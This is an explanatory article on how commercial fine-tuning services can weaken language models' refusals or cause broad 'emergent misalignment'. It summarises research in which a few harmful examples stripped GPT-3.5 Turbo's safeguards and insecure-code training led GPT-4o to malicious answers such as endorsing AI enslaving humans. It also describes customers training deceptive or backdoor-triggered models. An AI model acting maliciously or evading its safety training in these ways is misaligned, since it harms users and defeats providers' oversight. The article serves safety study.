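# Misuse of commercial fine-tuning services for language models

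## What does a commercial fine-tuning service let a customer change?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training, determine how likely each possible next token is. Fine-tuning changes these weights by training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Several AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the company trains a model on them using its own machines, and the customer's software then uses the fine-tuned model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests from one program to another.

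Businesses buy fine-tuning to get a model that sorts their documents, keeps to a fixed format or writes in a house style. The same training can make the model less likely to refuse requests that its developer's policy forbids, and it can change the model's behavior in ways that someone reading the training examples would not expect. Some customers want these changes and hide their purpose, while others cause them without noticing.

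The company that hosts and trains the model is the provider, and the business that orders the training is the customer. A downstream user is a person who uses the customer's product without having trained the model behind it. The base model is the provider's model as it was before the customer's training. (Researchers often use "base model" for a model that has had no training in following instructions or refusing. The models on sale through these services have normally had both, which is why there is something to weaken.)

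### One job, from upload to use

Suppose an insurer wants to sort its incoming letters into forty categories of its own. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the insurer would start with a file of examples. Each line pairs a prompt, here a letter and an instruction to classify it, with the answer the insurer wants. The insurer might take these pairs from old records, ask its staff to write them, or collect good answers from a larger model.

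The training file can be short. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples, sees improvements from 50 to 100, and advises customers to start with 50 good ones. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. Microsoft also sets the minimum at 10, but warns that so few will not noticeably influence the model's responses. This advice concerns how well the model learns the customer's task, not how few examples it takes to weaken its refusals.

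The insurer uploads the file, picks a base model and a training method, and starts the job. The service checks the file's format, and providers also screen the content of the examples. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, for example, CIO Dive reported that the company would run training data through its moderation systems. Training then takes minutes to hours, depending on the model and the amount of data.

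At the end of each epoch (one full pass through the examples), OpenAI saves a complete copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and it keeps the last three. Customers use checkpoints to go back to a version from before the model began memorising the examples instead of learning the general pattern. Every checkpoint is a working model, so one job can leave the customer with several models that behave somewhat differently. Google gives each checkpoint its own endpoint, an address to which software can send requests. OpenAI and Microsoft also let customers start another job from a fine-tuned model, so the model a business runs today may have been trained in several rounds, months apart.

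Before the customer can use the fine-tuned model, OpenAI tests it on 13 categories of harmful content and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. A model that passes gets an ID. The insurer replaces the base model's name with this ID in its software, which then sends the letters to the new model.

The insurer receives an ID for calling the model, while the weights stay on OpenAI's machines. According to ConductAtlas' *Fine-Tuning Data Ownership and Retention*, a third-party record of OpenAI's terms, a fine-tuned model belongs exclusively to its customer, and OpenAI does not share it with others. This privacy suits businesses with confidential data, but it also means that outside researchers, who routinely probe public models, have no direct access to the fine-tuned one. They can at most test whatever product the customer builds on it.

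### What training changes and prompting leaves alone

The insurer could have tried to get the same result by prompting, which means writing better instructions into each request. OpenAI recommends including a few examples of correct output in the prompt, a technique known as few-shot learning. These instructions affect only the request that contains them and leave the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can affect every request the new model receives, including requests on subjects that the training examples did not cover.

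The commercial reasons to fine-tune a model rather than only prompt it mostly concern volume. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists advantages including training on more examples than fit into a single request, shorter prompts, and faster replies. For safety, the important difference is that fine-tuning is harder for the provider to inspect. A provider can check the text of a prompt against its policy each time it arrives. Fine-tuning spreads what the customer taught the model over a great many numbers that no one can read as instructions, so the provider has to infer it from the training data or the model's behaviour.

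The behaviour that a customer trains into a model can depend partly on the prompt used with it. Chat models usually receive a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. Microsoft tells customers to use the same system message when they deploy the model as they did in training, because the model might otherwise not perform as they expect.

In supervised fine-tuning, the standard method, the service adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For one example with prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

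L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

To compute the loss, the service takes the probability that the model gave to each token of the customer's answer, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and reverses the sign. The loss is zero if the model gave every token a probability of one, and high if the model gave the answer a low probability.

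Suppose the correct category for a letter is three tokens long, and the base model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 0.22, or 1.02. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.98, the loss drops to 0.14. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, computes which direction to move each trainable weight to lower the loss on that batch, and moves it slightly in that direction.

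In this plain form, the formula has no term for whether an answer is true or safe, and none that preserves the model's earlier behaviour. The model's refusals survive only to the extent that training on the customer's answers happens to leave them intact. During a job, Microsoft shows customers the loss and the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. Both measure only how closely the model matches the customer's examples, so both can look excellent while the model's refusals deteriorate.

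Adjusting every weight of a large model for every customer would be expensive, so services commonly train an adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Take one such matrix, W, with 4096 rows and 4096 columns, which makes 16.8 million weights. The service leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with 4096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4096 columns. The model then computes with

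W′ = W + BA

B and A together hold 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the number in W. This technique is called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and the rank in this example is 16. The provider can keep a single copy of W for all its customers and store only a small B and A for each.

Microsoft tells its customers that LoRA approximates the original matrix with one of lower rank. This is slightly inaccurate, because LoRA leaves the original matrix intact and adds a low-rank change to it. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) describes LoRA more accurately, as adding a relatively small number of parameters to the model and training only those.

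An adapter can make large changes to W even though it has only 0.8% as many parameters. The product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, so it can shift any of the 16.8 million entries of W, but all the shifts have to be combinations of 16 patterns. Google lets customers choose the adapter size and tells them that a larger one can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time. The number of patterns needed to change a behaviour depends on the behaviour and can't be determined from the parameter count alone.

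Two other methods do not need a single correct answer for each prompt. In preference fine-tuning, the customer supplies a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Microsoft recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for fields such as mathematics and chemistry, where experts would agree on the right answer, and suggests that most customers start with supervised fine-tuning.

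With any of these methods, the customer changes the model's weights indirectly, by choosing the examples or the grader, a base model from the provider's list, and a few settings such as the number of epochs. These choices can change nearly any aspect of the output that the weights govern, from how the model lays out a table to how readily it refuses requests. The provider decides which models to offer, which data to accept and whether to release the fine-tuned model.

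### Four ways to arrive at an altered model

An altered model is a fine-tuned model whose safety behaviour has changed, by intent or by accident. Four quite different situations can produce one.

1. A malicious customer wants a capable model without its refusals and intends to use it for something that the provider forbids. The provider is the party that this customer has to deceive.
2. A customer may instead deceive its own users. It could train an assistant that looks neutral and quietly steers people towards a product or an opinion. The downstream users are the target, and the model may go on refusing every request that it ought to refuse.
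3. An honest customer may train on tampered data. Someone else has planted examples in a dataset that the customer bought, copied from the web or collected from its own logs, and the customer passes them on in good faith.
4. An honest customer may also weaken safety by accident, with data that nobody has tampered with. The insurer with its forty categories could be such a customer.

Cases differ in who is harmed, who should be held responsible, and how much help the provider can expect from the customer. A customer whose data was tampered with, or who weakened its model by accident, would want to know about the problem. When a model fails OpenAI's safety test, OpenAI tells the customer which categories fell short so that the customer can improve its data. This feedback is useful to honest customers, but malicious ones receive it too.

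The provider often cannot tell from the finished model whether the customer weakened its safeguards deliberately or by accident. A model that answers questions it should refuse may come from a criminal or from a careless software team, and the difference is what the customer knew. "Misuse" is therefore a slightly awkward label for the whole subject, since accidental weakening is not misuse but goes through the same upload, training and checks.

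### Who sells fine-tuning in December 2026

OpenAI, long the best-known seller of fine-tuning, is leaving the business. It began offering fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of businesses had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to company figures reported by The Decoder. OpenAI added GPT-4o in August 2024. On 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never used fine-tuning from creating fine-tuning jobs. On 2 July it extended the restriction to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

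Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, along with all their fine-tuned versions. A customer that fine-tunes one of them in the first days of January will be able to use it for little more than a week, although OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

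OpenAI has given commercial reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning and has not described the decision as a safety measure. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company's email to developers, in which OpenAI said that newer models follow instructions better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". OpenAI announced the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shutdowns only three months ahead, although it promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. The short notice is weak evidence of such concerns, because OpenAI names none and three months is its ordinary minimum for specialised variants.

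Some practitioners agree with the commercial explanation. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss says a few specialised firms train models more than ever, on their own hardware, while everyone else has moved the work into prompts, tools and tests around the model.

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own timetable. Under the schedule it had published by June 2026, the base versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini retire in October 2026. Existing customers can keep fine-tuning them until at least April 2027 and can run the resulting models until October 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will therefore remain in use at Microsoft for more than eight months after OpenAI switches off its own. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee who posts as davevoutila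 (2026) reported that hundreds of customers were using fine-tuned GPT-4o models, with traffic in the trillions of tokens.

Microsoft offers new customers other options. In May 2026 it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to what it calls "gated GA", general availability with restricted access. It has also added open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Microsoft gives the example of CoStar Group, which fine-tuned Ministral-3B, a small model from Mistral, to run the home search on Homes.com.

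Google still sells fine-tuning of a fairly recent model. Its July 2026 documentation has sample code for fine-tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, from the same month, lists Amazon's Nova models, several versions of Meta's Llama from 3.1 to 3.3, and only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, whose identifier dates it to March 2024. More generally, the closed models that customers can fine-tune tend to be older or smaller than the provider's best, which puts some limit on what an altered model could do.

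Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, fits that pattern only partly. Its service Tinker became generally available in December 2025 and trains open-weight models with LoRA. According to SiliconANGLE, these include Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

A provider's checks can achieve more with closed models than with open-weight ones. Outside customers can train Gemini 3.5 Flash only through Google's service, so a customer whom Google turns away cannot alter that model's weights. If a provider refuses to let someone train an open-weight model, that person can download the weights and train the model on rented hardware, though this takes some skill and money. OpenAI's withdrawal therefore closes one route to altered versions of closed models but does not affect open-weight ones.

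## Why can a small training set weaken a model's refusals?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to override most of its refusals. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which had opened for GPT-3.5 Turbo about two months before their report. For comparison, they also trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published.

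To measure the loss of refusals, the researchers collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the policy. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. The researchers kept the test requests out of the training data, so a high rate meant that the change had spread beyond the training examples.

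| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, which a business might use to make a model more helpful. The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system message with each dataset. Ten harmful examples weakened refusals far more than either harmless dataset did, but the results for the harmless datasets are relevant to many more customers, because they show that refusals can weaken without any bad intent. After fine-tuning, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were answered more often than other harmful requests, perhaps because the original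 safety training had covered them less well.

### What changed afterwards

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing and thought it might add safeguards. OpenAI now tests fine-tuned models before customers can use them, and a model that complied with nearly nine in ten harmful requests would presumably fail. It is unclear whether the study led to that test. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same seven authors, concluded that no mitigation then available was guaranteed to stop customers from producing harmful models.

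Researchers have since found this accidental loss of refusals in newer models. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a replication on the Mistral-7B family. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions or general instructions weakened its refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound.

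Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, but not always. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) examined several families of models with extra medical training. Safety declined in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but improved in UltraMedical. In MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size.

The text models in these studies all have public weights, so the researchers did not have to get past a provider's checks. The studies are good evidence that newer models share the weakness, but much weaker evidence about what a commercial service would release today.

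### Safety training mostly affects the opening

In 2023 the researchers could only suggest causes. In 2024 a group that included several of them argued for a more specific one, that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest largely unchanged (Qi, Panda and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*).

They tested this by comparing chat models with their pretrained versions, the models as they were before any training in following instructions or refusing. For this they needed a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the chat model gives a possible next token v the probability P(v), and the pretrained model gives it Q(v), the divergence is

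D(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and large if the chat model assigns high probability to tokens that are improbable under the pretrained model.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an answer to a harmful request can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with something else. The chat model assigns them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the pretrained model assigns them 0.10 and 0.90. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.95 × log 9.5 + 0.05 × log 0.056, or about 2.0. If at some later token the chat model assigns two options probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the pretrained model assigns them 0.50 each, the divergence is only 0.005.

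Qi and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without safeguards to generate harmful answers to the 330 test requests. At each token of an answer, they gave both models the request and the answer so far, then computed the divergence between the models' predictions for the next token. For Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within some twenty tokens.

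A change at the start matters so much because a model chooses each token in the light of those it has already written. The probability of a whole harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(the rest of h | x, h₁)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by making its opening unlikely. Suppose the opening has a probability of 0.01 and the rest, given that opening, has a probability of 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If fine-tuning raises only the opening's probability, to 0.8, the probability of the whole answer rises to 0.72.

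Real models behave much like this. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the harmful test requests. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal and let the model continue, that rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. When they supplied the beginning of a harmful answer instead, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half.

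Safety training probably affects mainly the opening of a response because models are rarely trained to refuse partway through. People who write model answers for training seldom write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately never produces a harmful continuation that could be penalized. Bach and colleagues add that early tokens receive stronger training signals anyway, because all later tokens depend on them.

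A model's safety depends mostly on the first few tokens of its answer, and fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the model's predictions for those tokens most. A model that refuses assigns the lowest probabilities to the opening tokens of a harmful answer, so the loss and the resulting corrections are largest there. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six.

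Harmless data can have the same effect, though a weaker one. Chat models often open with a stock phrase about being happy to help, whereas task data usually goes straight to the answer. The insurer's examples would too, since every answer is a bare category name. Training has to make the stock phrases much less likely, and the researchers suspect that this disturbs the refusal phrases that also come at the start of a response. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since training on a dataset of database queries raised the harmfulness rate to 13.6% in ten steps and to only 14.9% after more than 600.

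If this account is right, limiting changes to a response's opening tokens during fine-tuning should preserve refusals. With openly harmful examples, it largely did. A penalty on changes to the first five tokens kept the harmfulness rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training. The evidence from harmless data is less clear. On a set of dialogue summaries, the rate was 23.4% after ordinary training and 3.2% after training with the penalty, but the penalised runs also began with smaller training steps. The smaller steps alone gave 3.8%, and the penalty alone gave 23.1%. On the database queries, either change was enough by itself. Large early steps may therefore be a more general cause of accidental loss of refusals than changes to the opening tokens.

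Step size may also explain why the same harmless datasets barely affected Gemma (its rate stayed below 3%), even though its safety training was just as concentrated at the start. The researchers had trained Gemma with smaller steps throughout.

The opening of an answer is only part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training in returning to a refusal after a harmful start. Training on harmful examples then weakened this model's refusals less, but its harmfulness rate still reached 55.2%. Safety training can also be made to act beyond the opening. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a different order of safety training suppressed unsafe text almost three times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal state distinguishes harmful answers more clearly as the answer goes on. The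 position of the tokens doesn't explain why ordinary models make so little use of that information.

### Refusals that the new data never exercises

Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the developer's safety training as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. A customer's file of insurance letters, for example, contains nothing that calls for a refusal, so if a training step happens to make refusals less likely, no later step corrects it.

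On this view, the order of training should matter. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* summarises work by Ung and colleagues, who found that a model lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before. Adding refusal examples to the training data should also help, and it does up to a point. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on the Alpaca data, but only to roughly 20% when the data included refusal examples.

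"Forgetting" suggests that whatever produced the refusals has gone, and this seems to be wrong. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took models that almost never complied with harmful requests and trained them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, 85.7% of harmful requests then succeeded. (At least some of these models had only the researchers' own safety training, which may be easier to undo than a large developer's.)

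The researchers then examined the layers of computation that a request passes through before the model produces a token. They decoded the state after each layer as though it were the final one, a technique called the logit lens. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended up higher. They also copied internal states between the safe model and the fine-tuned one, and found that the last layer had the most influence on which signal ended up higher.

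If the refusal signal survives fine-tuning, refusals should be easy to restore, and training on a few safety examples did restore them. Even without further training, starting the answer with a refusal-style phrase halved the success rate of harmful requests.

Forgetting alone also doesn't explain why models lose refusals before other abilities that the new data doesn't exercise. In a parallel experiment by Guo and colleagues, accuracy on science questions dropped by only about 10%. They suggest that refusing depends on fewer features of the weights, which would make it easier to disrupt by accident. To test this, they estimated how much small changes to the weights in different directions would shift the probability of a given answer. The most influential direction accounted for 49% of the combined effect of the top 64 for refusals, and 27% for science answers. After fine-tuning, sensitivity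 to changes in part of the last layer had increased 11.2 times for refusals and 1.2 times for science answers.

Another possible reason is that safety training comes late and uses far less data than pretraining. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes an "elasticity" effect, in which this imbalance lets a model revert towards its pretrained behaviour when it is trained further. Refusals would then be fragile whatever the customer's data contains.

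### Shared weights and conflicting gradients

Weights that help a model refuse requests may also help it with unrelated tasks, such as sorting letters. Changing those weights to improve its sorting can therefore weaken its refusals.

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. Call the gradient of the customer's loss g_task and the gradient of a loss on refusal examples g_safe. A small step of size η on the customer's data then changes the refusal loss by about

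ΔL_safe ≈ −η (g_task · g_safe)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. In a model with two weights, g_task might be (1, 2) and g_safe (1, −1). Reducing the first weight would lower both losses, but the second weight would have to shrink to lower the task loss and grow to lower the refusal loss. Researchers call a negative dot product gradient conflict. Here it is 1 − 2, or −1, so a step of 0.1 on the task raises the refusal loss by about 0.1.

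*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) gives some evidence for such entanglement. When a model was trained on medical questions, most of the examples that improved its medical answers also changed it along directions that affected its other behaviour, and it became less truthful. In one of the four settings, though, training improved the other behaviour. The study measured qualities such as truthfulness and bias, so its results apply to refusals only by analogy.

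The gradient conflict explanation is more specific than the forgetting explanation because it predicts which examples should weaken refusals. Removing those examples should then preserve the refusals. Guo and colleagues compared harmless examples that conflicted strongly with safety, examples that conflicted little, and a random selection, and found that all three sets weakened refusals to a similar degree. They conclude that conflict can cause the loss but is not necessary for it.

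The formula may be one reason. A model that has learned to refuse well is near the bottom of its refusal loss, where g_safe is close to zero. The formula then predicts almost no change for any example, and the effect of training depends mainly on how steeply the loss curves upwards around that point. A ranking of examples could also miss conflicts that appear only during training. The experiment is therefore evidence against filtering out a few bad examples as a remedy, but it does not show that shared weights are harmless.

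These explanations can all be true. Shared weights allow a customer's data to affect refusals, the lack of refusal examples in that data leaves the effect uncorrected, and large steps on the opening tokens would explain why refusals weaken so quickly.

### Lost refusals and new abilities

Ten examples cannot teach a model to write malware, and the fine-tuned models in the 2023 study performed many tasks that their training examples did not cover. The same team's brief for Stanford HAI interprets this result as the removal of guardrails, which reveals undesirable behaviour that was there all along. Tests of pretrained models support this interpretation. Before any safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to most of the test requests, and Gemma-7B to 85.4%.

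A model that has only lost its refusals is thus limited to what its base model already knew. A customer who wanted to add dangerous knowledge would have to supply it in the training data. Some narrow training changes a model's behavior in ways that lost refusals don't explain, as in emergent misalignment, but that is a different effect from the one in the 2023 study.

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request and still give a harmless answer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), models trained on Alpaca generally complied with harmful requests more often than they produced harmful text. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared a detector of refusal phrases with Llama Guard, a moderation classifier from Meta. The two disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests. In 92% of those disagreements, the detector found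 no refusal but Llama Guard rated the answer safe.

The 2023 study avoided the simplest form of this error, because GPT-4 judged what each answer contained and the harmfulness rate counted only answers with the worst score. But GPT-4 was checking for policy violations, so the 88.8% harmfulness rate doesn't measure whether the instructions would have worked.

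## How can training on a narrow subject change behaviour elsewhere?

In February 2025, researchers reported that GPT-4o, fine-tuned only on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, and declared that AI should enslave humans. A loss of refusals can't explain these answers, because the users hadn't asked for anything harmful. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives a fuller account.

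The training set contained 6,000 machine-written coding tasks. In each one, a user asks for help with code, and the answer contains a security flaw that it doesn't mention. The researchers trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so they controlled little beyond the examples. After training, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks.

For the main test, the researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and again for coherence, so that the researchers could discard nonsensical ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo showed very little of the effect.

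These rates are averages over a few questions the researchers selected. They show that the behaviour spread, but not how often a product built on such a model would misbehave. Betley and colleagues give a similar caution.

### The same code, asked for openly

Betley and colleagues trained comparison models to find out what in the data caused the spread. One group learned from secure code written for very similar requests and did not become misaligned, so training on code was not the cause. Another group learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either.

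The two insecure datasets contained the same flawed code but differed in the assistant's apparent reason for providing it. In one, the assistant seemed malicious because it slipped security holes into unsuspecting users' programs, while in the other it seemed helpful because it supplied flawed examples on request. The content of the answers therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the answers determines how far the training generalises.

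The result of this control has another possible explanation. If every insecure answer follows a request for insecure code, the model can learn a narrow rule ("write flawed code when asked to"), which none of the eight test questions would activate. Models can learn such conditions. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues produced a model that was misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message. The control is consistent with both explanations, but the one based on intent is more speculative.

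An experiment without any training gives some support to the intent reading. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two ways of putting the same harmful financial advice into a model's prompt. When the advice appeared as earlier answers by the assistant, 32.4% of the scored answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when it appeared as documents. Sports advice gave nearly the same gap. Harmful text evidently has much more effect when it is presented as the assistant's own conduct, although examples in a prompt may not work the same way as examples in training.

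Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues trained some models to comply with harmful requests, and these models did so without becoming broadly malicious. The models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, similarly found no strong signal when they tested their own misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests. A model could therefore pass a safety test made up of harmful requests and still be dangerous to people who ask ordinary questions.

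Other groups have produced the same effect without code, by training models on bad medical, financial, legal and car-repair advice. The effect also does not depend on the training that turns a pretrained model into a safe assistant. Betley and colleagues found it in a pretrained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had never had such training, though they warn that its exact rate is hard to interpret because this model answers everything in code. They also concluded that stopping training early would not be a simple way to teach the task without causing the wider change.

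### A character inside the model

Researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal state. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into simpler parts. At any layer, the state is a long list of numbers, a. The autoencoder approximates it as

a ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

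Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and zᵢ measures how active that direction is on the current text. Almost all the zᵢ are zero at any moment, which makes it easier to see what kind of text activates each direction. Researchers call these directions features. OpenAI's autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer on pretraining text.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight fields, with correct versions of each dataset as controls. Only the incorrect versions caused broad misalignment. They then ran 44 test prompts through the models before and after training and identified the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.

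A rise in activity is only a correlation. To test for causation, the researchers steered the model, which means adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the internal state as the model writes:

a′ = a + c dᵢ

A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c weakens it. Wang and colleagues kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, with a limit on how incoherent the answers could become. The strongest of these activated most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on prompts telling a chatbot to play a character without rules. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers without any fine-tuning, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire.

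One explanation is that pretraining on human writing teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad answers about one subject makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give such answers, because doing so lowers the training loss. Those characters also behave badly on other subjects, so the model does too.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. It treats the model as a mixture of a helpful character and a malicious one, with odds of 1 to 1,000 on the malicious one. Suppose the malicious character would answer an ordinary coding request with insecure code 80% of the time, and the helpful one 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each insecure answer in the data multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16. Three such answers multiply them by 4,096, to about 4 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. If the user had asked for insecure code, both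 characters would have supplied it equally often, so the odds would not have changed. Real training does not follow Bayes' rule and takes far more than three examples, but the calculation matches the result of Betley and colleagues' control.

Two other observations by Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. A grader's score carries much less information than a written answer, so the training probably drew on something the model already contained. References to taking on a "bad boy persona" also sometimes appeared in the trained models' written reasoning.

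### Tests of the persona explanation

Other groups have since found similar features in open-weight models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the method on four of them. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misalignment. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before any misaligned model exists, which makes it harder to dismiss them as a by-product of the narrow training.

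The most direct challenge is Li, Dai and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Li and colleagues argue that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts, as ordinary learning does, and that talk of an evil persona obscures this. For each of 822 prompts they measured a distance from the training data inside the model as it was before fine-tuning:

distance(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

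Here h(x) is the model's internal state on prompt x, and μ is the average state over the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction, so prompts similar to the training prompts have a distance near zero. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less malicious after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal state before training partly predicts which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards.

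Li and colleagues found that the internal directions linked to misalignment can differ with the training data. If training simply switched on a general evil character, these directions should be much the same whatever the data, and distance from the training subject should not matter. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar, but the one from medical advice had almost nothing in common with the one from insecure code. They then took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed each direction in turn. Removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction from insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

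This is strong evidence against a single misalignment direction that works in every model, but weaker evidence against personas, because Wang and colleagues had already found ten features, which different datasets activated in different mixtures. For instance, models trained on code talked more about control and privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice tended to give harmful recommendations.

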